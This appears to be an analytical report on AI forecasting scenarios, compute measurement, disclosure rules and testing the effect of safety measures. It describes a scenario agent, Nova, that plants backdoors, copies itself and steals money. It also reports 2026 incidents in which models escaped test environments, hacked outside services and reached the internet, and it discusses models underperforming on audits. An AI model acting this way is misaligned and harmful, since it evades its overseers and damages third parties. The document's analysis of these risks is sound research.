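In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI agent named Nova secretly puts backdoors into its developer's systems. After its release in 2027, a user tells it to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft, before its developer and the US military shut the copies down. Governments respond by funding more alignment research. In 2029, the United States and China agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models, though companies may still develop them internally. The two countries also ban open-source models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP.

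Both endings begin with this agreement. In "Licensed utopia", researchers soon make models much harder to misuse, and the two governments partly relax the ban on releases. Researchers then learn to detect when a model is being deceptive, and six months later they can reliably correct it. After a year of debate, dozens of countries sign a treaty under which developers of the most advanced AI must hold a licence, submit to audits and pay a 25 percent tax. The treaty countries review the capability limit every year.

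In "Unstable pause", new models no longer reason in readable text, and the ban on releases prevents outside researchers from studying them. Alignment research falls behind. The two governments discuss a full halt, but neither can rule out that the other is secretly making chips without monitoring hardware. In 2031, the United States lets its leading developer run AI researchers on government projects for a year, and China does the same within days.

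Both endings include the same agreement, and in both CFG assumes that growth in training compute slows after the Nova incident. The first important difference is whether alignment research succeeds, and the licensing treaty comes only after it has. Comparing the endings therefore can't show how much the agreement or the treaty reduces risk. To isolate the agreement's effect, CFG would need a version in which the Nova incident happens and the two countries agree on nothing.

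The pair is better at exposing a weakness in the agreement. A ban on releases protects the public, but it could also keep safety researchers away from the models they most need to study. In Gan's model, half of safety learning comes from studying models in use, so such a ban could slow safety research. Gan doesn't consider a ban, but the problem is easier to notice in a story about how one would work in practice.

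Another scenario, Plateau, has two endings that depend on whether one very large training run succeeds. If it disappoints, investment falls and AI becomes a useful, ordinary tool. If it produces more reliable agents, a competitor soon releases a similar open-weight model with protection against malicious changes. Researchers break the protection, and hackers use the modified models to attack businesses and local governments. Several governments then ban publishing models above 10^26 FLOP, but nobody can recall the copies already online. This pair has a clearer starting point than Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but the first change is in capability, not in a safety measure.

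### Scenarios defined by policy or by capability

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from MIRI, describes four scenarios that differ in how governments respond to AI. In the first, countries build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI projects, and eventually use it to halt frontier development. In the second, the US government races to build superintelligence and gain control over AI worldwide. In the third, governments continue today's light regulation. In the fourth, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

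| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

*Barnett and Scher's risk ratings. Harmful lock-in includes a stable global dictatorship.*

Barnett and Scher consider light regulation the default, so it is the closest scenario to a reference path. Compared with light regulation, a national project makes misuse less likely but increases the risks of war and harmful lock-in. A model with only one kind of catastrophe would not show this trade-off.

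The ratings are less useful for judging whether a halt would work. Barnett and Scher say the ratings follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. They describe a halt that lasts until researchers can make advanced AI safe, so a low risk of losing control is almost part of the definition. They list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a drawback, but the risk ratings don't clearly reflect it. They also favoured a halt from the start and consider the other three strategies reckless.

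Their account of sabotage is more informative because they identify a condition that could fail. AI companies would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but not so much that rival governments could no longer see the companies' progress and interfere with it. Even a government that likes the balance of threats might upset it by improving security.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). Comparing two of these scenarios can show what faster progress would change, but not the effect of a safety measure.

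The slowest OECD scenario assumes less AI progress than the slowest British ones. According to The Northlines, a news site, the OECD range begins with a plateau at roughly today's level, whereas the Government Office for Science expects substantial improvement even in its Slow Burn scenario. Planners who used only the British set would therefore not test their plans against AI that stops improving.

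### How the sets were made

The Government Office for Science still relies on the method it used in 2023 to make its first set of scenarios, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. More than 70 experts contributed. The office took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations, and removed those that seemed implausible or inconsistent. Experts then chose five by vote from a shortlist of 13. For the 2026 update, the office separated job losses from adoption, rewrote the scenarios and sought comments from government workshops and outside reviewers.

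CFG turned its nine drivers into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI has automated AI research and whether at least 20 countries have a binding safety agreement. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG checked the answers in pairs and triplets, discarded combinations that didn't fit together, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry commented on drafts. The OECD based its scenarios on expert insights and a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, according to its *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

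Scenario developers can use consistency checks to remove impossible futures, but they also choose which possible ones to keep. CFG left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though it didn't consider those futures unlikely. Readers therefore can't treat the share of scenarios that end badly as the probability of a bad outcome.

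None of the sets gives probabilities for its scenarios. The British office excluded probabilities from the project, and CFG considered them but chose to focus on the decisions that could lead to each future. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* says only that all four of its paths are plausible. Barnett and Scher rate the risks within each scenario but not how likely the scenario is.

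Agreement between the sets is also weak evidence that they are right, because they share contributors. Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, advised both CFG and the British office. CFG also consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, and used their *AI 2027* project to set upper limits on training compute.

### Testing a policy against the stories

A set of scenarios can still show where a policy would fail. Suppose a government required AI developers to keep safeguards on their models. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, so the government would at least know whom to regulate. In Open Frontier, users can remove the safeguards, and Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese models. An official could learn this without knowing which scenario is more likely, and might then add protection for the hospitals and power grids that attackers would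 target.

The result depends on which scenarios the official uses. Britain's health department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off for its study because it wanted to know how the health system would cope with advanced AI. That choice was reasonable for its question, but it left out both scenarios in which progress slows. If a test used only those three scenarios, a hospital that planned to hire fewer staff because it expected better AI would look safer than it should.

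The test can also identify a problem without showing its size, because another writer could invent different reactions to a rule without breaking any stated assumption. The Government Office for Science describes effects that run in opposite directions. For example, poor cooperation between countries probably makes AI less secure, but serious incidents could persuade countries to cooperate. How a story about a treaty ends depends on which effect its writer considers stronger.

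Events do little to settle such questions, because the main turning points in the British scenarios come in 2028 or later and the office expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios. A few details are easier to check. In Plateau, CFG's slowest scenario, the largest public models of mid-2026 used well over 10^27 FLOP, at least twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. CFG therefore overestimated the growth of training runs, unless developers have trained larger models without disclosing it, but this comparison does not test whether its release ban would work.

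Scenario writers could make their claims about safety measures easier to examine by changing one decision at a time. In "Unstable pause", safety experts ask the US government to share the newest models with a few trusted outside scientists, and the government hesitates. A third ending could begin with the government agreeing. Writers would still have to judge the consequences, but critics would know which decision was meant to cause them.

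## How much of the driver can be observed

Most of the quantities behind the forecasts can be only partly observed. They fall between what Google or Microsoft spent on buildings and equipment last quarter, which anyone can look up, and how much compute OpenAI used to train its latest model, which nobody outside the company knows. The table orders the quantities from best to worst observed.

| Quantity | Where the public figure comes from | Uncertainty | Forecasts that depend on it |
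|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Companies' accounts | Small for past totals, larger for the part spent on AI | Epoch AI's investment paths |
| AI chips in operation | Chip sales and an assumed installation time | Between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* |
| One company's compute | Power capacity, cloud bills, analysts' estimates | A factor of 1.1 to 1.6 either way | *AI 2027*, Whitfill and colleagues |
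| The share of it that goes to research | Accounts and press reports | Perhaps a factor of 2 | The pacing proposals, Gan, *AI 2027* |
| Training compute of a closed model | Epoch AI's estimates | A factor of 10 to 30 | Epoch AI's count of large models |

### Spending and chips

Past spending is the most reliable figure because listed companies have to publish their accounts. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the largest cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year. It is harder to tell from the accounts how much of the money goes to AI. In early 2025 Meta said it expected to put most of that year's capital spending into its core business instead of generative AI. But the core business includes large AI models that select posts and advertisements, so the statement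 doesn't show how much Meta spent on AI chips.

Anthropic rents its chips, so its compute appears in its accounts as a running cost. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 and disclosed $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Press reports from the spring had put the cost at about $3 billion for the first quarter and $6 billion for the second, which adds up to almost exactly the filed total, so leaked spending figures are sometimes accurate. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion.

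Future spending is much harder to determine, even from a filing. Anthropic redacted the total of its compute commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two outside estimates, at least $518 billion from Reuters and up to $807 billion from MarketWatch, and warns that they count different things. Some of the larger figure may never be spent, because one deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, allows Anthropic to leave at 90 days' notice from early 2027.

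Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI works the number out from financial reports and analysts' figures. It estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Dean's growth rate for *AI 2027* implies 18 or 19 million by the same date, so this part of the forecast was close.

However, a purchased chip may still be sitting in a warehouse. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

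Power capacity offers a second way to count chips, but published figures measure different things. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *Europe 2031*, assumes about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of the same year. Much of the gap is probably due to definitions, as the 10 gigawatts may cover only the chips and not the servers around them. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment. At that density, 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts, or 25 to 38 with cooling and other overheads.

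China's share of the world's AI compute also depends on the unit. It is 11.5 percent by power but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. Under a treaty like the one in *AI 2040*, a quota in gigawatts would give China a very different amount of compute than a quota in H100-equivalents.

### One company's compute

Counting the chips a company owns doesn't show how much compute most frontier developers use. Epoch AI keeps separate databases for owners and users because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs receive. Its September 2026 estimates for the five largest American developers vary considerably in quality.

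| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | 90 percent range | Factor either way | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.3 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1.6 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 1.4 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 1.6 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
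| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.1 | Its data centres in Memphis |

*Millions of H100-equivalents. The factor is the square root of the top of the range divided by the bottom.*

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its power capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from these figures. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia hardware, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation. It then divides the capacity by the power each type of server draws.

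As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices. The two methods give similar figures for the end of 2025, at 1.74 and 1.64 million, but differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by one method and 3.2-fold by the other, a large difference for a forecaster extending the trend.

The central figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. The gap may exist because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Google's and Amazon's chips. Some physical evidence supports the 1.4-gigawatt figure. Two Amazon campuses probably supplied Anthropic with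 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it rents many other chips elsewhere.

For Google and Meta, the uncertain step is estimating how much compute the parent company gives its AI lab. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that its estimation models involve some guesswork, and the documentation calls the 2024 figure for DeepMind's share "a fairly unprincipled guess". A developer's total can also change by 10 to 25 percent depending on whether it includes the compute that Microsoft, Amazon and Google use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers.

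The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the world's operating stock if installation takes three months and 51 percent if it takes six. Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing faster than the rest. Epoch AI calculates that if the two held a combined 20 percent and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would use about 80 percent within five years. After that they could grow only about as fast as chip production, which would make their compute much easier for an outsider to track.

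### Research, training and customers

The pacing proposals would limit the share of compute used for capability research, and outsiders know far less about this share than about total compute. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its 2024 compute budget on research and development, most of it on experiments. In 2025, it spent about half of its compute budget on research and development.

That shift makes total compute a poor stand-in for research compute. Epoch AI's power-based estimates show OpenAI's total compute growing 4.5-fold during 2025. If OpenAI divided its chips between research and other uses in the same proportions as its spending, its research compute grew only about threefold, from roughly 290,000 to 870,000 H100-equivalents. Whitfill and colleagues' model takes R&D compute as its input, so an analyst who used total compute instead would have predicted much faster progress for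 that year.

Anthropic's filing gives a firmer number, though for a broader category. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Even if all of that went on compute, it was 27 percent of the company's compute spending, so at least 73 percent went to other uses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free users accounted for up to $640 million of the remainder, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use.

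The filing doesn't break the figure down further. The 66 percent includes safety research and whatever Claude does for Anthropic's own staff, so it is a lower bound for the whole group, not for capability research alone. It is also a share of dollars, which may differ from the share of compute because a company can pay different prices for the chips it uses for research and for customers.

Still, the filing supports the earlier estimates. Analysts had put Anthropic's R&D share for 2025 at about 60 percent, and the filing implies that at least 62 percent went to uses other than serving paying customers. The two figures cover slightly different uses, but they are close enough to suggest that the press reports behind the estimate were sound.

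Paying customers accounted for at most 44 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent a year later. At OpenAI, their share rose from about a quarter in 2024 to half in 2025. The falling customer share in *AI 2027* fits Anthropic's accounts but not OpenAI's, so one company's split is a poor guide to frontier AI companies as a whole.

Part of the contrast comes from accounting. Anthropic pays for the compute that runs its models on other companies' clouds and counts it as a cost. OpenAI's 2025 figures leave out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which might increase OpenAI's total by as much as 25 percent. Including the full 25 percent would lower OpenAI's research share from 50 to 40 percent.

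The models' recommendations also depend on these shares. In Gan's model, extra safety compute should always come from capability research when the share is above 64 percent. OpenAI's 2025 figure is below that threshold, and Anthropic's floor for the broader category is just above it.

Even with an exact research share, we could infer little about the compute used to train any one model. At 40 percent efficiency, half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or 45 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute. The fleet limits the size of a training run, but a run could use any amount of compute below that limit. A forecast of how many models exceed 10^26 FLOP therefore has to use the size of the fleet, one of the best-observed quantities, to estimate the compute of individual training runs, the worst-observed.

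### How the errors combine

An analyst can estimate a company's research compute by multiplying the world's stock of chips, the company's share of it, and the share the company uses for research. For illustration, suppose the stock is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the company's share by 1.3, and the research share by 2. A factor of 2 means the true value is probably between half and twice the estimate.

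If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, so multiplying the three factors would exaggerate the total. The analyst instead adds the squares of their logarithms:

ln *F* = √[(ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 2)²] = 0.84.

The combined factor *F* is about 2.3. Compute that grows 3x a year takes ln(2.3) / ln(3) = 0.76 years, or about nine months, to grow by that factor. The analyst therefore can't tell whether the company had the research compute on the chart nine months ago, has it today, or will have it nine months from now.

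The research share accounts for two thirds of this uncertainty, measured by the squared logarithms. If the company published that share, the combined factor would fall to 1.6, or about five months of growth. An exact count of the world's chips would lower the factor only to 2.1, or eight months.

Real errors may not be independent. If all three went in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 3.9, equal to 15 months. Other errors cancel out. An analyst who knows OpenAI's power capacity but underestimates the world total will overestimate OpenAI's share, and multiplying the total by the share will still give the right figure. For OpenAI, it is better to start directly from the power figures.

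A constant percentage error also does not affect a growth rate. If Epoch AI undercounted OpenAI's chips by 30 percent every year, its growth estimate would still be correct. An error that changes from year to year does distort the rate, as would happen if an analyst assumed a constant research share for OpenAI between 2024 and 2025.

### How far forecasts of the driver move

Good data on the present don't make the future much easier to predict. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI accelerators by 28 percent for 2028, to $758 billion, and by 40 percent for 2030, to $923 billion. These cuts imply earlier forecasts of just over $1 trillion for 2028 and about $1.5 trillion for 2030, so the new forecast for 2030 is lower than the old one for 2028. Forecast annual growth between those two years fell from about 21 percent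 to about 10 percent.

EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that the cut was made mainly because frontier developers added new subscription and usage revenue more slowly in the third quarter, and because lenders and investors became less willing to fund data centres, especially those without a large cloud company behind them. Delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity mattered less. One quarter of revenue and a change in financing conditions were enough to lower a forecast for four years ahead by 40 percent. OpenAI had sharply raised its own projections earlier in the year.

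Lower spending also doesn't always mean fewer chips. SemiAnalysis cut its 2026 to 2030 revenue forecast for Broadcom's custom chips by 11 percent because cheaper memory had reduced their price, but it left the number of chips unchanged. An analyst who converted the new revenue forecast into chips at the old prices would infer a drop in compute that SemiAnalysis doesn't expect.

*AI 2027* and *Europe 2031* differ by a similar amount. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, has AI compute reaching 435 gigawatts in 2030, while *Europe 2031* expects about 370 gigawatts in 2031. *Europe 2031* assumes that capacity grows 1.25x in the final year, which implies a little under 300 gigawatts in 2030. The *AI 2027* figure for that year is about 1.5 times as high.

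The lower figure reflects a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Around 700 should exist by 2031, enough in theory for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. But other products also need the machines, and memory and packaging limit output too. If half of the machines' capacity went to AI chips, the total would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the forecast. This is a useful check on the total, but it isn't independent, because *Europe 2031* took its starting method from *AI 2027* and its slowdown from the AI Futures Project's later work.

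Its estimate for Europe comes from a list of existing and announced data centres, whose total capacity grows from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Companies may never build some of the announced sites, which would make the estimate too high, but the list also leaves out sites they haven't yet announced, which would make it too low. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

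### Measuring adoption

Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how a survey words its question, even though adoption seems easier to observe than compute because surveys can ask firms directly whether they use AI. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it broadened the question to any business function, and the share of firms that reported using AI rose from about 10 to about 18 percent. A forecaster who drew a line through both figures would mistake the change in wording for growth in adoption.

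Surveys that ask firms only whether they use AI also don't measure how heavily they use it. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. The number of customers paying it at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Existing customers increased their spending about ninefold on average, which a yes-or-no question would not detect.

Revenue reflects that growth but also depends on prices. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, so a customer who spent the same amount could complete about 1.7 times as many tasks. Anthropic also reports that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so its revenue partly depends on how many chips it could rent. An analyst who treats adoption and compute as separate drivers would count the same shortage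 twice.

The British government's adoption axis also includes how much AI may do without permission. This is probably the part that matters most for safety, and neither the Census question nor company revenue measures it. Logs of what AI agents do and how often a person approves their actions would be a better measure, but the companies that run the agents hold those logs.

### Verified disclosure

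An outsider who knows a company's research share only to within a factor of two could probably notice a fall from 64 to 15 percent, but might miss a fall from 64 to 35 percent. A rule that limits research compute therefore needs better information than the public has, and Larsen and Dean propose to get it through "verified compute allocation disclosures".

Each company would first log every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the user and the time. Depending on the job, the log would also record the model, the data, a transcript, and whether the results feed into training. The training record matters because a company can train on its conversations with customers, which makes part of the computing it does for customers research as well.

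The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. It would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet switched on. Finally, it would publish the shares, and an independent auditor would verify them.

The auditor could check total compute fairly easily because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and their cloud providers have separate records of what they supplied. Gan also cites work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one. Idle compute needs more attention. It makes up 7 percent of the total in Larsen and Dean's example, so a company already at a 15 percent cap on research compute would exceed the cap by almost half if it secretly used all its idle compute for research.

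Sorting the jobs is the hardest part. A training method that makes a model follow its instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its users didn't want, and also makes it a better product. Larsen and Dean would count work on such a method as capability research. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as no company can gain much capability from work not classed as capability research.

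That rule makes cheating harder, but it could discourage useful safety research. Safety teams whose work had any capability benefit would have to compete for the same 15 percent as the teams building the next model, and a company under commercial pressure might favour the model builders. A narrower definition would protect those safety teams but make it easier for companies to relabel capability work as safety work. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

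Gan's model shows roughly how much good sorting would help. If customers can use all the compute that research later frees, a regulator who doesn't know whether safety work also advances capability may choose a rule that leaves the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Knowing whether safety research is weak wouldn't reduce that gap at all. The comparison assumes that the regulator gets the information free and without error, but reviewers classifying thousands of jobs can't provide it on those terms.

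## Whether the effect of a safety measure can be tested

To work out what a safety measure achieved, an analyst has to compare what companies did with what they would have done without it. Even perfect records of how companies use their compute would show only what they did. The seven cases treat this problem differently.

| Case | Safety measure | Where it enters | Output | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
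| Investment paths | None | Nowhere | 61, 235 or 528 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | Price-performance, length of runs, spread of compute across models |
| Compute slowdown | None, though a cap could slow compute in the same way | The driver | Month-long tasks four years later | Split between training and experiments |
| *AI 2027* | A vote to slow the leading company | The story, in October 2027 | Who controls superintelligence, which comes four months later | Events before the vote |
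| *AI 2040* | A treaty between the US and China | The story, in 2029 | Superintelligence ten years later | Events before 2029 |
| Pacing proposals | A cap on compute for capability research | The split of compute | A delay of about a year | Total compute |
| Safety-compute model | A larger share for safety research | The split of compute, and through it the hazard | Risk of catastrophe down from 75 to 51 percent | Growth of compute, dates of capabilities |
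| Scenario sets | Treaties, licences or a halt | The story | Descriptions and ratings | Very little |

Three of the cases are mainly about delay. Whitfill and colleagues calculate the delay from slower growth in compute, the AI Futures Project and Larsen and Dean estimate it for the pacing rules, and *AI 2040* sets it at ten years as part of the plan. Only Gan calculates risk. *AI 2027* and the scenario sets narrate what the measure achieves, and Epoch AI's investment paths include no safety measure.

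### One path at a time

Suppose the United States adopts the 15 percent cap in 2027, and AI that can replace human researchers arrives in 2029. The date alone would not show whether the cap had caused a delay. Larsen and Dean could say that the cap delayed its arrival by a year or more, while Naam, who doubts that takeoff is near, could say that the AI would have arrived in 2029 anyway.

A safety measure's effect on risk is harder to check than the delay it causes. Gan calls the results "a conditional scenario built from risk judgments", and a single takeoff would be weak evidence about them. The chance of a safe takeoff is 49 percent if the extra safety research lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, as Gan estimates, and 25 percent if it has no effect. A safe takeoff would therefore only roughly double the odds of Gan's estimate relative to no effect, and a catastrophe would lower them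 by about a third.

No one observes a path without safety measures, either. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has run automated monitors on much of its internal training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitors use roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference they monitor. A trend fitted to data from this period will include the effect of that overhead, so an analyst who simulates a cap on top of the trend will estimate only the effect of adding the cap to existing safety measures.

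### The pauses of 2026

The closest thing to an experiment so far is a series of interruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time.

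On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training reinforces the behaviour that earns high scores. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

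The September pause was wider and shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as restarting reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, so the pause began on 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from a pilot review. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they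 had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's higher-risk reinforcement learning environments.

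GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a delay. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had planned to release it in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an update. But they received a different model, which OpenAI might have released in November in any case. A company can also use a model in its own research while withholding it from customers, so the delay to customers doesn't show that capability was delayed.

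For the training pauses, even the amount of compute affected is unknown. OpenAI writes that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figures. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, the natural control group, doesn't help much because Anthropic was pausing some of its own training at around the same time. OpenAI also slowed down partly because its internal research was progressing rapidly. If companies tend to pause when progress is fast, a simple comparison of months with and without a pause will make pauses look less effective than they are, or even counterproductive.

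The pauses are more useful as a check on an assumption in the risk models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses Gan's takeoff model, assumes that safety research continues while a pause stops capability research. In August this was only partly true. OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work in the move to more secure systems, but a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting. Much safety research requires running the model under study, so a pause that begins because the model keeps escaping will probably interrupt some of that research too. Gan's estimate of what a 12-month pause would achieve may be too favourable for such a pause.

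### What a capability index could show

An effect on capability might appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the index combines benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability C equals the difficulty D should score 50 percent. The statistical fit finds the values of C, D and α that best match the known scores. It uses no information about dates or compute, which matters because an index that used dates would provide little, if any, evidence of a delay.

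Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a complete two-week standstill would reduce progress by about half a point, and the 11 days in September would reduce it by 0.4 points. Half a point changes the expected score by at most about 3 percentage points on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a steep slope, and by about 1 percentage point on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a shallower slope. Before looking at any data, Epoch AI assumes that scores on a typical benchmark scatter by around 10 percentage points.

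The 90 percent intervals for the best models of 2026 extend about 3 points, or two and a half months of progress, in either direction. Each interval measures the uncertainty in a model's position relative to two older models that fix the scale, so two recent models probably share some of the error. Comparing two models directly could therefore be more precise than comparing their separate intervals. Epoch AI changed its method in November 2026, partly to allow such direct comparisons.

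Even with better statistics, the effect of a two-week pause would be too small to distinguish from the normal irregularity of releases. Between September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and June 2026, developers raised the record 12 times, at intervals of 16 to 104 days and in steps of 0.3 to 6 points. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing about two weeks after it announced the August pause, scored 167 in Epoch AI's September figures, 4.5 points above the record Claude Fable 5 had set 12 weeks earlier. The trend would have added 3.3 points in that time. This doesn't show that the pause made OpenAI faster, because the difference is well within the error and most of Astra's training probably came before the pause.

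*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, claims that the method can detect rapid accelerations. The paper tested a simple case in which progress speeds up at a single point and stays fast, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. A pause is harder to detect because progress slows and then recovers within weeks.

The effect of a lasting cap would be much easier to detect. With a slowdown factor of 3.1, growth would fall from 14 points a year to 4.5, and the score would be 3 points below the old trend after about four months. An outsider could then be fairly sure that progress had slowed, but not that the cap was the reason. Lower spending, as in SemiAnalysis's forecast, or longer construction times could also have slowed progress.

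The AI Futures Project wants auditors to test models that companies use only internally, partly with private benchmarks. Auditors could then measure progress without waiting for models to be released. But companies would have a reason to make their models underperform, since a high score could bring tighter limits. The project thinks auditors could detect this, for example by training a model on AI research tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. If auditors missed it, ineffective limits would appear to work. The effect of the limits would also be harder to measure if a regulator adjusted them in response to scores, because the strictest limits would then coincide with the fastest progress.

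### Scoring a projection with the real driver

Climate scientists can't observe what would have happened under different emissions either, and the emissions in an old projection never match the real ones. They partly get around this by testing a projection's assumed inputs separately from the model's response to them. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed temperatures. The paper then divided each projection's warming by its assumed change in radiative forcing (the heating effect of greenhouse gases and other outside influences) and compared this ratio with the observed one. On this test, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

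The middle scenario in James Hansen's 1988 climate projection overestimated warming, largely because it overestimated forcing, the change in Earth's energy balance that drives warming. This was partly because governments adopted a safety measure, the Montreal Protocol. The scenario did not account for how far this treaty to protect the ozone layer would reduce gases that also warm the planet. The projection was still about right on how much warming a given amount of forcing produces.

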